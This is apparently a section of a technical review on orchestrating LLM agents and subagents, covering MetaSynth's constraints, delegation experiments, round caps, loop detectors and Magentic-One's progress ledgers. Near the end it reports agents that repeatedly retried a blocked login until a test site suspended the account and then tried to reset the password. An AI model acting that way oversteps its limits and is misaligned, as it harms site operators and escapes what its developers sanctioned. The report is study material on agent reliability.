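Davidson, Seguin and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning-Driven Synthetic Data Generation and Evaluation*, did test the parts of a comparable system, called Simula. It first draws up trees of categories for a subject. For stories about cats, these might cover the type of cat, the format and the audience. It then picks a combination such as "house cat", "poem" and "travel enthusiast", and turns it into a writing instruction, in this case for a haiku about a house cat's adventure. (Davidson and colleagues call this instruction a "meta prompt", but it plays the role of a brief.)

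The basic version used only the broadest categories and generated each item directly from them. Writing detailed instructions first, and making half of them more complex, increased the variety among similar items. Using more specific categories increased variety across the whole dataset. Adding a critic that checked the results made no noticeable difference to variety.

Simula's critic checks whether an item meets its instructions, while MetaSynth's analyst compares a document with earlier ones and suggests what to do differently, so this result doesn't show that the analyst is useless. But it does suggest that variety depends more on what goes into the brief than on reviewing the output. If so, the analyst's suggestions may matter more than its ability to reject a document.

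### What the constraints leave open

The required calls rule out some short loops, but "reject and write from scratch" allows a longer one. An orchestrator can call every required agent in the right order and still indefinitely repeat the cycle of writing, summarising, comparing and rejecting.

The analyst has no fixed standard for when a document is "sufficiently distinct", and the meta-prompt calls for at least two experts to confirm that a document is diverse. The second expert can therefore reject a document the first approved.

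Some of the other rules could also cause loops. The orchestrator is supposed to verify that each document is exactly 400 words long, which is difficult for a model without a word-counting tool. A strict checker could repeatedly reject good documents for being a few words too long or too short. Riaz and colleagues describe the finished documents as averaging 400 words, so the orchestrator probably didn't apply the rule very strictly.

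The meta-prompt for instructions also contains two conflicting rules. The orchestrator must include all relevant information in every call, but it must avoid repeating identical information to experts. Several of the required agents need the text of the same document, so the orchestrator can't follow both rules literally.

The only limit on rewriting is the request to finish all the documents within 256 rounds. For a run of 50 documents, the number in the paper's runtime figures, each document needs at least four calls: one each to write it, summarise it, compare it and get a second opinion. The keyword call and the final output bring the total to 202 rounds, leaving 54. Each draft the analyst rejects uses three rounds, so there is room for 18 rejections across all 50 documents. If the orchestrator uses a separate round to output each document, there is room for only one rejection.

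The toy example had about 55 rejected drafts, which would take 165 rounds. An orchestrator in that position would have to exceed the requested limit, accept documents that are too similar or stop early. Riaz and colleagues don't report how many rounds their runs took or how often the analyst rejected a document, so we can't tell how close the real runs came to the limit.

Kulikov and colleagues do report how many attempts this kind of cycle can take. Their orchestrator prompts a subagent to write a question about a computer science paper, has a weak model and a strong model try to answer it, and sends the answers to a judge. The orchestrator accepts the question only if the strong model averages at least 65%, the weak model scores below 50%, and the gap is at least 20 percentage points. Otherwise, it sends the question writer feedback on what went wrong and requests a new question from a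 different angle.

Accepted questions took an average of 6.59 attempts, and some took more than ten. In a version for legal documents, where a judge decided without fixed thresholds, the average was 4.98 and the maximum was 19. Only about 2% of the accepted legal questions passed at the first attempt. These averages leave out the cycles that never succeeded. The system processed over 10,000 computer science papers and accepted 2,800 questions, and it gave up on a paper when it reached a preset limit on steps. (Each attempt involves several calls, so these numbers aren't comparable with the 256 rounds in MetaSynth.)

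Across 880 rounds that came before an accepted question, 80% of the failures were questions that the weak model found too easy. The questions still changed between rounds. The first was usually about the paper's general argument, and later ones were about particular steps in an algorithm or numerical results. A count of repeated objections would have missed this change and wrongly suggested a stall. Kulikov and colleagues credit the judge's feedback for the change, although they don't test a version without it.

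Riaz and colleagues describe MetaSynth's procedure as "prone to breakdowns" even with these constraints. They say they had to discard many iterations but don't give a number. They suggest that practical use may require more robust ways to keep the orchestrator coherent.

If some of these breakdowns were loops, they weaken the claim about the constraints but don't refute it, because free delegation might have broken down even more often. Because of the discarded work, the finished documents come only from the parts of runs that went well, and their quality is weak evidence of how reliably the orchestrator avoided loops.

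Work can also drift off task without becoming repetitive. In the illustration about agriculture, an early question concerns genetically modified crops and gut bacteria. After the Complexity Expert suggests a scenario and the Question Editor Expert rewrites the question, it is about investigating an outbreak of a disease that spreads from animals to people. The new question is harder and different enough to pass a test for novelty, but the instructions say that questions must be based only on the document, which was about the risks of modified crops.

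### How varied the documents were

Riaz and colleagues measured variety with seven automated metrics. The main one is the Task2Vec diversity coefficient, which Miranda, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Scale*, adapted for text. It works by taking random batches of text from a dataset and training the last layer of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on each batch. The next step is to record which of the model's parameters matter most for predicting that batch, as a list of numbers. If $u$ and $v$ are the lists for two batches, the coefficient is the average, over many pairs of batches, of the cosine distance

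$$1 - \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}.$$

This distance is zero when the two lists point in the same direction. If every batch contains similar text, the same parameters matter each time, so the coefficient is low.

The values are hard to interpret on their own, so Miranda and colleagues give reference points. The finance figures in this table come from Riaz and colleagues, who may have used different settings, so comparisons between the two papers are only approximate.

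| Text | Diversity coefficient |
|---|---:|
| One token repeated almost throughout | 0.05 |
| US patents | 0.158 |
| Finance documents from template prompting | 0.158 |
| Abstracts of biomedical papers | 0.168 |
| Finance documents from MetaSynth | 0.179 |
| Finance documents from Common Crawl | 0.212 |
| C4, a large collection of web pages | 0.237 |
| Tokens chosen at random | 0.40 |

MetaSynth closes about 39% of the gap in variety between template-prompted and real finance documents, but its documents remain noticeably less varied than real ones.

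The coefficient doesn't measure quality, since random tokens get the highest score. But Miranda and colleagues found that more diverse training data can help. They trained models on patents, on biomedical abstracts and on a mixture of the two, using the same amount of text each time. The mixture had the highest coefficient of the three, 0.195, and the models trained on it were the best at predicting general web text.

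The metrics also did not reveal that MetaSynth's finance documents strongly favoured a few topics, such as cryptocurrency, decentralised finance and ESG (environmental, social and governance) investing. Riaz and colleagues noticed this and think it probably comes from the way Anthropic trained Claude 3 Sonnet. Part of the analyst's job is to spot overused topics, but each analyst sees at most 50 summaries from one run. A topic that appears twice in every run would look fine to every analyst and still appear in nearly 1,900 of the 47,000 documents.

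### Results after training

Riaz and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on 25 million more tokens from various sources and tested it on five benchmarks in each field. These are the average scores for the main comparisons:

| Additional training data | Finance | Biomedicine |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 63.40 | 52.94 |
| Real documents | 64.31 | 50.19 |
| Half real documents, half template prompting | 63.23 | 50.48 |
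| Half real documents, half MetaSynth documents | 65.18 | 54.95 |
| MetaSynth documents only | 62.34 | 55.23 |
| MetaSynth documents, instructions and responses | 65.99 | 60.22 |

The full MetaSynth data raised the finance average by 2.59 points and the biomedicine average by 7.28. The paper's headline figures of 4.08% and 13.75% are these gains expressed as percentages of the original scores. The average on nine benchmarks of general ability fell slightly, from 66.4 to 65.2 after the finance training and to 65.8 after the biomedical training.

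The fairest comparison between MetaSynth and template prompting uses the two mixtures that are half real documents. Claude 3 Sonnet wrote the synthetic half of both, but MetaSynth's half led to scores 1.95 points higher in finance and 4.47 points higher in biomedicine. The benefit is therefore unlikely to come only from training a small model on a stronger model's writing.

The finance results are less consistent than the biomedical ones. Riaz and colleagues tried seven combinations that included MetaSynth data, and all seven beat the original model in biomedicine, but only two did in finance. Training on MetaSynth documents alone reduced the finance average to 62.34. Most of the drop came from one benchmark, which tests finding the names of people, places and organisations in financial text. The score there fell from 58.14 to 48.72. The original model beat every retrained model on this benchmark,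 and Riaz and colleagues point to earlier doubts about the benchmark's quality. Without it, the average for documents alone would have risen from 64.7 to 65.7.

Comparing MetaSynth with template prompting doesn't isolate the effect of required agents or example calls, because MetaSynth also has an orchestrator, several subagents, a record of summaries, chances to rewrite and many more model calls. Testing the constraints would require a second orchestrator with the same seeds and budget but a free choice of experts. Even then, better training data wouldn't show that the constraints reduced loops unless someone also counted the failed runs.

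### The cost of a document

On a single thread, MetaSynth took about 3.6 minutes per document, or three hours for 50, while template prompting takes a few seconds. With 64 threads, MetaSynth produced about 3,200 documents in three hours. At that rate, the full set of 47,000 would take about 44 hours, compared with nearly four months on one thread.

At five seconds per document, template prompting could write 43 documents in the time MetaSynth takes to write one. A developer could generate many more documents than needed and keep only the most varied. Riaz and colleagues don't compare the two methods given equal time, so we don't know whether this would work as well as MetaSynth.

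Davidson and colleagues point out that training usually costs much more than generating the data, so a slower method can save money overall if it produces a smaller and better dataset. Their full system needed up to five times as many calls per item as their basic method, but it usually produced the better model. It is less clear that a slower method is worthwhile for MetaSynth, where the difference in running time is much larger.

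## Tests of fixed against free delegation

Riaz and colleagues did not test their claim about MetaSynth's constraints, but three papers from late 2026 compare freer and more constrained versions of the same system. None reports how often runs fell into repetitive loops, so they are mainly evidence about scores, costs and how the systems delegate.

### A required first call

The closest test of a required agent comes from *MS-Eval* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 166 office tasks, such as surveying research papers and turning the results into a spreadsheet and a slide deck. The researchers wrote an ideal delegation plan for each task. They judged that 89 of the tasks call for subagents and that a single agent can handle the other 77 efficiently enough.

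They compared four versions of one system, with the open-weight model DeepSeek-V4-Flash in every role:

- Free choice. The orchestrator decides whether to call a Planner, an Explorer that can only read, or a Coder that can also write files.
- Required Planner. The subagents are the same, but the orchestrator must call the Planner before doing anything else. It then has to follow the plan unless the evidence contradicts it.
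- Specialists. The orchestrator chooses freely, but six specialists, such as an Academic-Literature-Researcher and an Office-Report-Builder, replace the Explorer and the Coder.
- Ideal plan. The task description ends with the researchers' own plan, which names the subagents, their subtasks and their order.

| Version | Delegated when useful (of 89 tasks) | Delegated needlessly (of 77 tasks) | Success rate | Steps | Cost |
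|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Free choice | 42 | 7 | 0.95 | 1.05 | 2.2 |
| Required Planner | 75 | 47 | 0.92 | 1.38 | 2.4 |
| Specialists | 74 | 44 | 1.02 | 1.08 | 2.0 |
| Ideal plan | 87 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 3.2 |

The last three columns are ratios to a single agent's results. They follow from the paper's normalised scores. For example, a cost score of 31.2% means that delegation cost $(1 - 0.312)/0.312 \approx 2.2$ times as much. Each row covers only the tasks on which that version delegated, so small differences between rows don't mean much. When subagents work in parallel, only the slowest one's steps count.

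This table doesn't count calls to the Planner as delegation. Requiring one call to the Planner led the orchestrator to call the other subagents much more often, including on 40 more tasks that didn't need them, probably because it has to ask the Planner which subagent, if any, should do each subtask. The extra delegation didn't bring a higher success rate, and the runs took 38% more steps than a single agent's, so requiring an agent can add rounds as well as save them.

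The two prompts also differ slightly in wording, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of requiring the Planner. In the free version, the orchestrator may reuse a subagent's output only if it meets a named standard. The required-Planner version has a simpler instruction to trust outputs that meet their standard.

### Naming the subagents

All the delegating versions include general delegation rules in the orchestrator's prompt, one of which is that any later section specifying which subagents to use "strictly overrides default delegation judgment". Ding and colleagues scored named coordination (the ideal-plan version) separately from free delegation (the free-choice version).

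The orchestrator mostly followed the named plan. Its calls covered 96.6% of the responsibilities in the ideal plans, compared with 18.8% under free choice. However, following a near-perfect plan left the success rate about the same as a single agent's. It cut the number of steps by 13% and more than tripled the cost.

These plans specify much more than names. The research survey plan has three stages, with two, five and two subagents, and specifies each subagent's task, permitted tools and required output, as well as what the orchestrator must check between stages. The result therefore applies to a detailed plan for a known task, and a fixed meta-prompt can't provide such a plan for tasks nobody has seen yet.

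The specialist version shows that delegation can increase without a requirement, which matters for tests of required agents. The orchestrator was free not to call the specialists, yet it delegated on 118 tasks instead of 49. More specific names and descriptions may have caused the increase, but the prompt also has seven examples of when to delegate instead of four. Every delegating version includes such examples, so the study can't show what they contribute.

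The effect may also depend on the model. When eight models used the specialist version, MiniMax-M3 delegated needlessly on 9.0% of the 77 tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 57.1%, and GPT-5.6 Sol on 93.5%. Ding and colleagues tested the required Planner only on DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

The surrounding program stopped a run after six consecutive repetitive tool calls, but Ding and colleagues don't report how many runs ended this way. Counts for each version would have been direct evidence on whether required calls prevent loops.

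### Fixing the order of decisions

Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Before Thinking*, leave the orchestrator free to call any number of subagents for any purpose. What they fix is how it reaches each decision. Their Meta-Reasoning Agent repeats four stages:

1. Assess: update a short account of what the run has established.
2. Propose: list possible next actions, without seeing the remaining budget.
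3. Evaluate: compare their likely value with their cost, and choose.
4. Dispatch: brief the subagents and select which earlier outputs each one sees, or submit an answer.

The comparison system, the Direct Control Agent, has the same subagents but makes each decision in a single call that includes the whole history. The researchers tested both systems on 30 olympiad-style proofs, 120 visual puzzles (ARC-AGI-2), 507 long reasoning problems (LongCoT-mini) and 200 tasks that require rebuilding a program from its documentation and observed behaviour (ProgramBench). Each system could make up to 100 model calls per problem, or 1,200 on ProgramBench, counting both orchestrator and subagent calls.

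| Model | Proofs | ARC-AGI-2 | LongCoT-mini | ProgramBench |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.7 → 91.3 | 77.5 → 84.2 | 53.5 → 62.7 | 46.9 → 48.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 93.3 → 94.6 | 75.8 → 79.2 | 64.7 → 65.1 | 63.7 → 71.5 |
| Opus 4.8 | 78.0 → 80.2 | 77.5 → 80.0 | 65.3 → 66.5 | 65.3 → 67.2 |

In each cell, the first score is for direct control and the second is for staged control. Staged control did better in all 12 comparisons, though some margins are small.

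The two systems had the same call allowance but used different shares of it. On ProgramBench, direct control with GPT-5.5 used about 18% of its 1,200 calls, while staged control used between 89% and 101%, depending on the model. Staged control can go slightly over because subagents already working when the limit is reached can finish. More calls don't guarantee a better result. Direct control with Opus 4.8 roughly doubled its calls as its allowance grew from 400 to 1,200, but its score rose only from 62.7% to 65.3%.

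Staging also uses up a small call budget quickly, because each cycle needs at least four orchestrator calls before any subagent starts. With 25 calls and one subagent per cycle, staged control allows at most five cycles, while direct control allows twelve. On ProgramBench with 400 calls, staged control with Opus 4.8 scored 56.6%, compared with 62.7% for direct control.

It's hard to say which part of the design helped. As Dahal and colleagues acknowledge, the four stages, the shorter account of the run and the tools for looking up earlier work all changed together. The prompts suggest two more possible causes:

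- The rules for stopping differ. On ProgramBench, the staged orchestrator has to continue for as long as another subagent would "add more than nothing". The direct orchestrator may finish when it considers the program ready. This could explain part of the difference in how many calls they used.
- On ProgramBench, only the staged orchestrator gets a full sample brief. It sees a bad one, consisting of the label "merge_cli_quirks", and a good one that names the files, the changes and the test for success. Dahal and colleagues describe sending a bare label as the biggest failure of the dispatch step, so this example may well matter.

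The study therefore mixes an example call with several other changes.

Dahal and colleagues don't count loops either, but parts of the staged design seem well suited to avoiding them. On ProgramBench, the account of the run includes a list of dead ends so that later cycles don't try them again. The account is also much shorter than the history under direct control, which exceeded a million characters in the longest proof runs. The orchestrator may therefore see less repetition that it could continue. Testing this would require a version of the staged design that changes only the account.

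The staged agent did worse than direct control on the chess problems in LongCoT-mini. Based on an initial look at those runs, Dahal and colleagues suspect that extra checking led the agent to abandon correct answers.

### Briefs the orchestrator doesn't write

*Where Autonomy Belongs* (Ai, Liu et al., 2026) takes almost every decision away from the orchestrator. Its system, EvoTrias, is for program evolution, in which models repeatedly write candidate programs, test them and build on the best ones. The orchestrator only schedules work. It queries a separate control program to find out whether to continue and how many tasks to start, then creates that many subagents.

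The control program gives each subagent its context directly, including an earlier candidate to improve, other candidates for inspiration, and relevant notes from past attempts. If the best score has stopped rising, the program may also add a new direction to try. The orchestrator never handles this material, so it can't leave any of it out. It also can't keep a run going indefinitely, because the control program ends the search after a fixed number of attempts (50 in the main experiments).

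These choices are fixed in software, but each subagent is still a full coding agent that decides what to edit, which tools to use and how to repair its mistakes.

Ai and colleagues tested this division of labour directly. In one version, the control program chose the starting candidates, the lessons to share and when to change direction. In the other, the coding agent writing each candidate made those choices itself, with access to the full history. The model, construction instructions and budget were the same. They ran each version three times on two problems:

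| Problem | Control program decides | Coding agent decides |
|---|---:|---:|
| Packing circles into a square | 2.634 | 2.625 |
| Designing a signal filter | 0.760 | 0.639 |

The improvement was about 0.3% for packing, where scores were already close to the best known, and 19% for the filter. Runs where the coding agent decided also used 19–28% more tokens, because the agent kept rereading a growing history.

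This is good evidence that software can make some decisions better than the agent doing the work, although three runs per version is a small sample. But it doesn't test free delegation in the 2024 sense, because neither version has an orchestrator that writes its own briefs, and the freedom in the second version belongs to the subagents.

Two of the other experiments are more relevant to loops. EvoTrias normally starts with four different approaches, and a subagent replaces any two that would lead to the same core strategy. With only one initial approach, the average filter score fell from 0.733 to 0.676, and results varied much more between runs. Without the new directions that the system requests when progress stops, the score fell to 0.704. Both results suggest that requiring variety in what subagents receive helps, but Ai and colleagues measured final scores, not how often the search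 stalled.

### When a requirement causes a loop

A badly designed requirement can cause the problem it is meant to prevent. Most model providers offer a setting, often called `tool_choice`, that controls whether the model must call a tool. With "auto", the model can call a tool or answer. With "required", every output must include a tool call. Since a subagent can be a tool, a developer might use "required" to make an orchestrator delegate.

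Suppose the surrounding program ends a run when the model answers without calling a tool. Leaving the setting at "required" then has the following effect:

1. The orchestrator calls a research subagent.
2. The program runs the subagent and adds its reply to the history.
3. The program calls the orchestrator again, still with the setting at "required".
4. The history may now contain everything the orchestrator needs, but it can't simply answer, so it calls the subagent again.
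5. The program returns to step 2.

Even a perfect orchestrator would be stuck, because the setting forbids the only output that can end the run.

The developer moseshu (2025), in *how to force use tool and send the result to llm?*, reported this problem to the makers of OpenAI's Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents. Without the setting, moseshu's agent sometimes skipped a tool it was supposed to use, but it went into an infinite loop when the setting was "required". The documentation for AG2, another agent framework, also warns that forcing tool calls can make it hard for agents to take different actions.

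OpenAI's SDK now resets `tool_choice` to "auto" after a tool call, unless the developer turns this off. In the example above, the orchestrator would have to call the researcher once, and could then answer or make another call. A developer can instead have the program treat a tool's result as the final answer, so the model doesn't need another turn.

Forced calls are also safer if the model finishes by calling a tool. Dahal and colleagues' two agents each end a run by calling a tool named "finish", so an orchestrator with this tool could satisfy "required" and stop in the same output. This doesn't help if the developer forces one particular tool, such as the researcher, on every turn.

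With the automatic reset, however, the setting guarantees only the first call. Suppose an orchestrator should always consult a summariser and then an analyst, as in MetaSynth. It might make the required call to the summariser and then answer without calling the analyst, because the setting has returned to "auto".

### Once before finishing, or on every turn

"Call this agent once before finishing" and "call an agent every turn" sound similar, but only the second makes it impossible to finish. Let $A$ be the set of required agents, and let $n_a(t)$ be the number of completed calls to agent $a$ by round $t$. Under the first rule, the orchestrator may finish in round $t$ if

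$$n_a(t) \geq 1 \quad \text{for every } a \in A.$$

These counts never go down, so the rule can't block the orchestrator again once it has called every agent. With three required agents, the rule adds at most three calls.

MetaSynth's requirement is somewhere in between, because every new document has to go to the analyst. A call about the previous draft doesn't count:

| Rule | When the orchestrator may finish | Can the rule keep a run going indefinitely? |
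|---|---|---|
| Call the analyst once before finishing | After one completed call | No |
| Call the analyst about every new draft | After the analyst has seen and approved the latest draft | Yes, if every review leads to another draft |
| Call an agent on every turn | Never, unless finishing counts as a call | Yes, always |

Checking every new draft is often worthwhile, since a review of an old draft provides little information about the new one. The risk is that the outcome then depends on the checker, and some checkers reject correct work.

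A program can require a call to an agent without forcing a call on every turn. It can leave the setting at "auto" and, when the orchestrator tries to finish, check whether the required agents have replied. If the analyst hasn't replied, the program can force a call to the analyst for one turn and then go back to "auto". Until then, the orchestrator can choose when to consult the analyst.

### An experiment to separate the two constraints

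MetaSynth combines required agents with example calls, and none of the three newer studies varies the two separately. Doing so would take four versions of the same orchestrator:

| | No example calls | Example calls |
|---|---|---|
| Agents optional | $P_{00}$ | $P_{01}$ |
| Agents required | $P_{10}$ | $P_{11}$ |

Here each $P$ is the share of runs that end in a repetitive loop. The average effect of requiring the agents is

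$$\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[(P_{10} - P_{00}) + (P_{11} - P_{01})\bigr],$$

and the average effect of the example calls is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[(P_{01} - P_{00}) + (P_{11} - P_{10})\bigr].$$

A negative number means fewer loops. The two constraints might also work better together than separately. For example, requiring an analyst may achieve little if the orchestrator doesn't send it the earlier summaries. The experiment can measure this interaction as $(P_{11} - P_{10}) - (P_{01} - P_{00})$.

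All four versions should list the same agents with the same descriptions, because Ding and colleagues' specialist version shows how much delegation can change without any requirement. The versions without MetaSynth's example calls could include a sample brief for an unrelated agent, such as Suzgun and Kalai's question about the distance between two points. Every version would then show the correct format, so the comparison would test whether showing the orchestrator what each agent needs helps.

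The researchers would have to define a loop in advance, for example as three drafts in a row rejected for the same reason, and count every run they start. It would also help to record how often the orchestrator calls each agent, because an example call might reduce loops by improving the briefs or just by leading the orchestrator to call the analyst more often.

Every version needs many runs because results can change even without delegation. Ding and colleagues compared the specialist version with a single agent 1,328 times, across eight models. In 559 of these comparisons, they attributed the difference to the main model working without calling any subagents. The prompt's wording or chance must account for many of those differences.

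As a rough guide, suppose a constraint cuts the share of looping runs from 20% to 10%. For an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, the number of runs needed on each side is about

$$\frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times (0.2 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.9)}{(0.2 - 0.1)^2} = 196.$$

Each side of a comparison combines two of the four versions, so 98 runs per version, or 392 in total, would be enough to measure both average effects. Measuring a combined effect of the same size would take about four times as many runs. At MetaSynth's reported speed with 64 runs at once, the 392 runs would take about 21 hours.

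## Round limits, stall detectors and other stops outside the prompt

Required agents and example calls affect what the orchestrator is likely to write, but they can't end a run. The surrounding program can, because it makes every model call and can stop making them. A cap on rounds set in the program is therefore binding, unlike the 15 rounds requested in the 2024 meta-prompt.

The difficulty is deciding when to stop. The available methods range from a counter to a model that judges the run, and each makes its own kind of mistake:

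| Stop | What it reads | When it fires | Typical mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on rounds, time or money | A counter, a clock or the bill | At a fixed total | Ends long but healthy runs; lets a loop continue up to the total |
| Cap on depth | The number of agents above the current one | When an agent at the limit tries to delegate | Doesn't limit repeated calls at one level |
| Exact-repeat detector | Calls, and sometimes their results | After a set number of matches | Misses reworded calls; may stop useful rechecks |
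| Similarity detector | The meaning of calls | When they are too alike | Confuses similar subtasks with repeats |
| Progress check by a model | The plan and the history | After several rounds judged to be stalled | Accepts claims of progress that aren't true |
| Progress check by fixed rules | Test results, files or data | When a measure stops changing or crosses a threshold | Uses a measure that doesn't reflect the work |

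### Caps on rounds, time, money and depth

A round cap is the easiest stop to build. OpenAI's *running agents*, from its Agents SDK documentation, describes a loop much like Algorithm 1. The program raises an error if the run exceeds `max_turns`. The copy of the SDK reference in Tessl's *core agents* gives a default of 10 turns. LangChain gives a default of 25 steps for LangGraph, its framework for representing an agent as a graph of steps.

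LangChain tells developers who hit the limit unexpectedly to look for a cycle, but adds that complex graphs may reach it naturally. Its example for those graphs raises the limit to 1,000, which would also let a real loop run 40 times as long.

A cap on each agent can also leave the whole run with a very high limit. Suppose an orchestrator and two layers of subagents each have their own cap of 10 turns, and every turn above the bottom layer calls one new subagent. The run can then make

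$$10 + 10^2 + 10^3 = 1{,}110$$

model calls without any agent exceeding its cap. A single budget for the whole run would avoid this.

Time and money are natural units for such a budget. *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (Khurana, 2026) describes a system that builds data pipelines. Its monitor warns after an agent has run for 60 seconds and treats 300 seconds as critical. The corresponding spending thresholds are 80% and 100% of the budget. Elapsed time doesn't show whether a subagent is stuck or waiting for a slow test suite, and a fast loop can make many calls in five minutes. A spending cap at least limits the financial damage directly, whatever the cause.

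### Finding loops that have no cap

Developers can leave caps out, disable them or attach them to the wrong loop. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched for these mistakes in agent code on GitHub. They define an "infinite agentic loop" as a failure in which a feedback path keeps triggering model calls, tools or other agents without an effective limit.

One example comes from the Bisheng project, whose code keeps calling a model for as long as the model requests a tool. After each web-search request, the code adds two messages to the history and sends the longer history back to the model. Nothing forces the loop to end if the model keeps requesting tools.

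Their tool, IAL-Scan, looks for such paths without running the code:

1. It translates each project into a common description of its loops, model calls, tool calls, stored state and limits. This includes connections that a framework makes behind the scenes, such as the transitions in a LangGraph workflow.
2. It joins these elements into a graph and finds groups in which every element can reach every other. Execution could go around such a group repeatedly.
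3. It keeps a group if an agent can reach it and if repeating it would make costly calls or keep enlarging the stored state.
4. It checks whether a limit covers the whole path. An exit that depends on the model's output doesn't count as a limit. A cap on an inner agent doesn't count either if the repetition happens outside that agent.
5. A language model, GPT-5.5, reviews the remaining cases and removes likely false alarms.

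Hou and colleagues ran the tool on 6,549 Python repositories built on eight frameworks, a total of 33 million lines of code. The first four steps produced 340 candidates, and GPT-5.5 reduced these to 74 alerts. Two of the researchers reviewed every alert independently and settled disagreements by discussion. They confirmed 68 failures in 47 projects, a precision of $68/74 = 91.9\%$. The six false alarms did have working limits, but in places hard for the tool to find, such as a framework's default of three iterations.

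Unlimited retries were the most common pattern (17 cases), followed by unlimited tool calls (16) and agent conversations with no turn limit (14). When the model returns an empty output, the code of an assistant published by NVIDIA adds the message "Respond with a real output" and tries again, with no limit on the number of retries.

The tool's high precision doesn't show how many loops it missed. The researchers checked alerts raised only by two simpler methods, a coding agent and a model reading files one at a time, and found seven more real loops. All three methods may have missed others. The tool's last step also gives different results from run to run. On the same 340 candidates, GPT-5.5 kept 68 of the confirmed failures in one run, 64 in another and 60 in a third.

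The 47 projects make up only 0.7% of the sample. However, this measures how often code allows endless repetition, not how often agents get stuck. An orchestrator that sends the same useless brief until it reaches a cap of 25 wouldn't count, because its loop has a limit.

### Making each subagent keep some of the work

A depth cap stops subagents from endlessly handing down the same task, but it also blocks useful delegation beyond the cap. In *LCM*, Ehrlich and Blackman (2026) instead propose a rule about the work being delegated. LCM (Lossless Context Management) is the memory and delegation system in their coding agent, Volt.

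To create another subagent, a subagent must fill in two extra fields, `delegated_scope` for the part of the work it is handing off and `kept_work` for the part it will still do itself. If it can't name any work it is keeping, the program rejects the call and instructs it to do the work directly.

In the earlier example of planning a trip to Lisbon, a subagent couldn't pass the whole job to a "travel expert". It might choose the hotel itself and delegate the daily itinerary. The next subagent would have a smaller job, and would have to do part of it itself.

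Suppose a task consists of $n$ indivisible pieces, and let $w_i$ be the number assigned to the $i$-th subagent in the chain. If every subagent keeps at least one piece, then

$$w_{i+1} \leq w_i - 1.$$

The chain can therefore contain at most $n$ subagents, because the last one has a single piece and nothing left to delegate. This limit depends on the pieces being indivisible. If each subagent could keep half of its job and delegate the other half, the jobs would keep shrinking but the chain would never have to end.

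The argument also depends on the declarations being meaningful. A subagent could declare that it is keeping "the final review" and delegate everything else, and every agent below it could do the same. Each would keep some work, but the main task would never shrink.

The rule doesn't apply to the main agent, which has no parent, or to read-only exploration agents, which can't create subagents. It also doesn't apply when an agent divides its work into parallel tasks. Ehrlich and Blackman argue that parallel tasks don't form nested chains, but an agent could presumably put nearly all of its work into one task, and the agent receiving that task could do the same.

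Volt has no depth limit, and its evaluation showed no runaway delegation. That is weak evidence for the rule, because the evaluation didn't include a version of Volt without it, and the benchmark tested combining information from long inputs, which Volt mostly handles with a tool that processes list items in parallel. A generous depth cap would have little downside and would protect against meaningless declarations.

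### Detecting repeated calls

A repeat detector can stop a loop well before it reaches a cap. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes one that computes a fingerprint of each tool call, a short code derived from the tool's name and arguments. Identical calls have the same fingerprint, so the detector compares each new one with those of the last 20 calls. It catches a loop within three repetitions. The developers added it after agents kept repeating the same call, for example to read a file that didn't exist. Their earlier safeguards took many more rounds to respond, and also reacted when an agent used the same tool repeatedly with different arguments.

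This kind of repetition is common in some settings. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) found that an agent made exactly the same call on three or more consecutive turns in 12.4% of one model's samples and 28.9% of another's.

A fingerprint of the call alone can stop useful work, such as rerunning the tests after each change to the code. *DeLoop* (2026) avoids this by including the result. If $a_t$ is the call at step $t$ and $o_t$ is its result, the signature is

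$$x_t = (\kappa(a_t), o_t),$$

where $\kappa$ removes differences in formatting. A step counts as a repeat only if its whole signature has appeared before. In one run, an agent counting clusters of servers searched for an unvisited server three times without marking the one it found. All three searches returned the same coordinates, so the second and third were repeats. If the agent had marked the server after the first search, the next search could have returned a different server and wouldn't have counted.

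An exact match that includes the result would miss many loops between an orchestrator and its subagents, because two subagent replies with the same content rarely have exactly the same wording. *The cognitive companion* (2026) similarly objects that even OpenHands, which it considers the most advanced current framework, relies on fixed rules for five patterns of getting stuck, and that such rules can't recognise reasoning that repeats in different words.

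A program can compare the meanings of briefs by turning each one into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and measuring how close the lists are. This might catch an orchestrator that asks three differently named experts for the same missing figure. But "check the 2019 accounts of company A" and "check the 2019 accounts of company B" are also very similar, and both may be necessary. A lower similarity threshold catches more loops but stops more legitimate work. Similar calls are therefore a better reason to check for progress than to end the run.

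### Magentic-One's ledgers and stall counter

Fourney, Bansal and colleagues (2024) built a progress check into Magentic-One, Microsoft's agent system. Its orchestrator directs four subagents: one browses the web, one reads files, one writes code and one runs it.

The orchestrator starts by writing a task ledger. This lists the known facts, the facts to look up, the facts to work out and some educated guesses, followed by a plan. In every round, it then fills in a progress ledger by answering five questions:

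- Is the request complete?
- Is the team repeating itself?
- Is it making progress?
- Which subagent should act next?
- What should that subagent's instructions be?

If the orchestrator finds a loop or a lack of progress, it adds one to a stall counter. In the experiments, it could continue with the current plan while the counter was at 2 or below. Above that, it had to consider what had gone wrong, update the task ledger and write a new plan. The subagents also cleared their contexts before starting the new plan. The threshold allows some time to recover from a small error before the orchestrator has to replan.

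Other limits end the run after a maximum time or number of attempts. The orchestrator then reviews the record and gives its final answer or best guess. An answer is often more useful than an error message, but the user needs to know that it may be a guess.

To test the orchestrator, Fourney and colleagues replaced it with a simpler one that only chose which subagent should act next. Performance on GAIA's validation set fell by 31%. The simpler version also had no ledgers, plans, loop detection or explicit instructions to subagents, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of the stall counter.

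The full system still got stuck. The most common problem in an automated analysis of its logs was repeating unproductive actions without changing strategy, such as running the same failed web search again. During development, a configuration error prevented the agents from logging in to a test website. They kept trying until the site temporarily suspended the account, and then tried to reset the password.

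The main weakness is that the orchestrator assesses its own run. If it wrongly reports progress, the counter doesn't rise, so a stalled run may not reach the threshold even though the program can enforce it exactly.

### Structured records, fixed rules and human review

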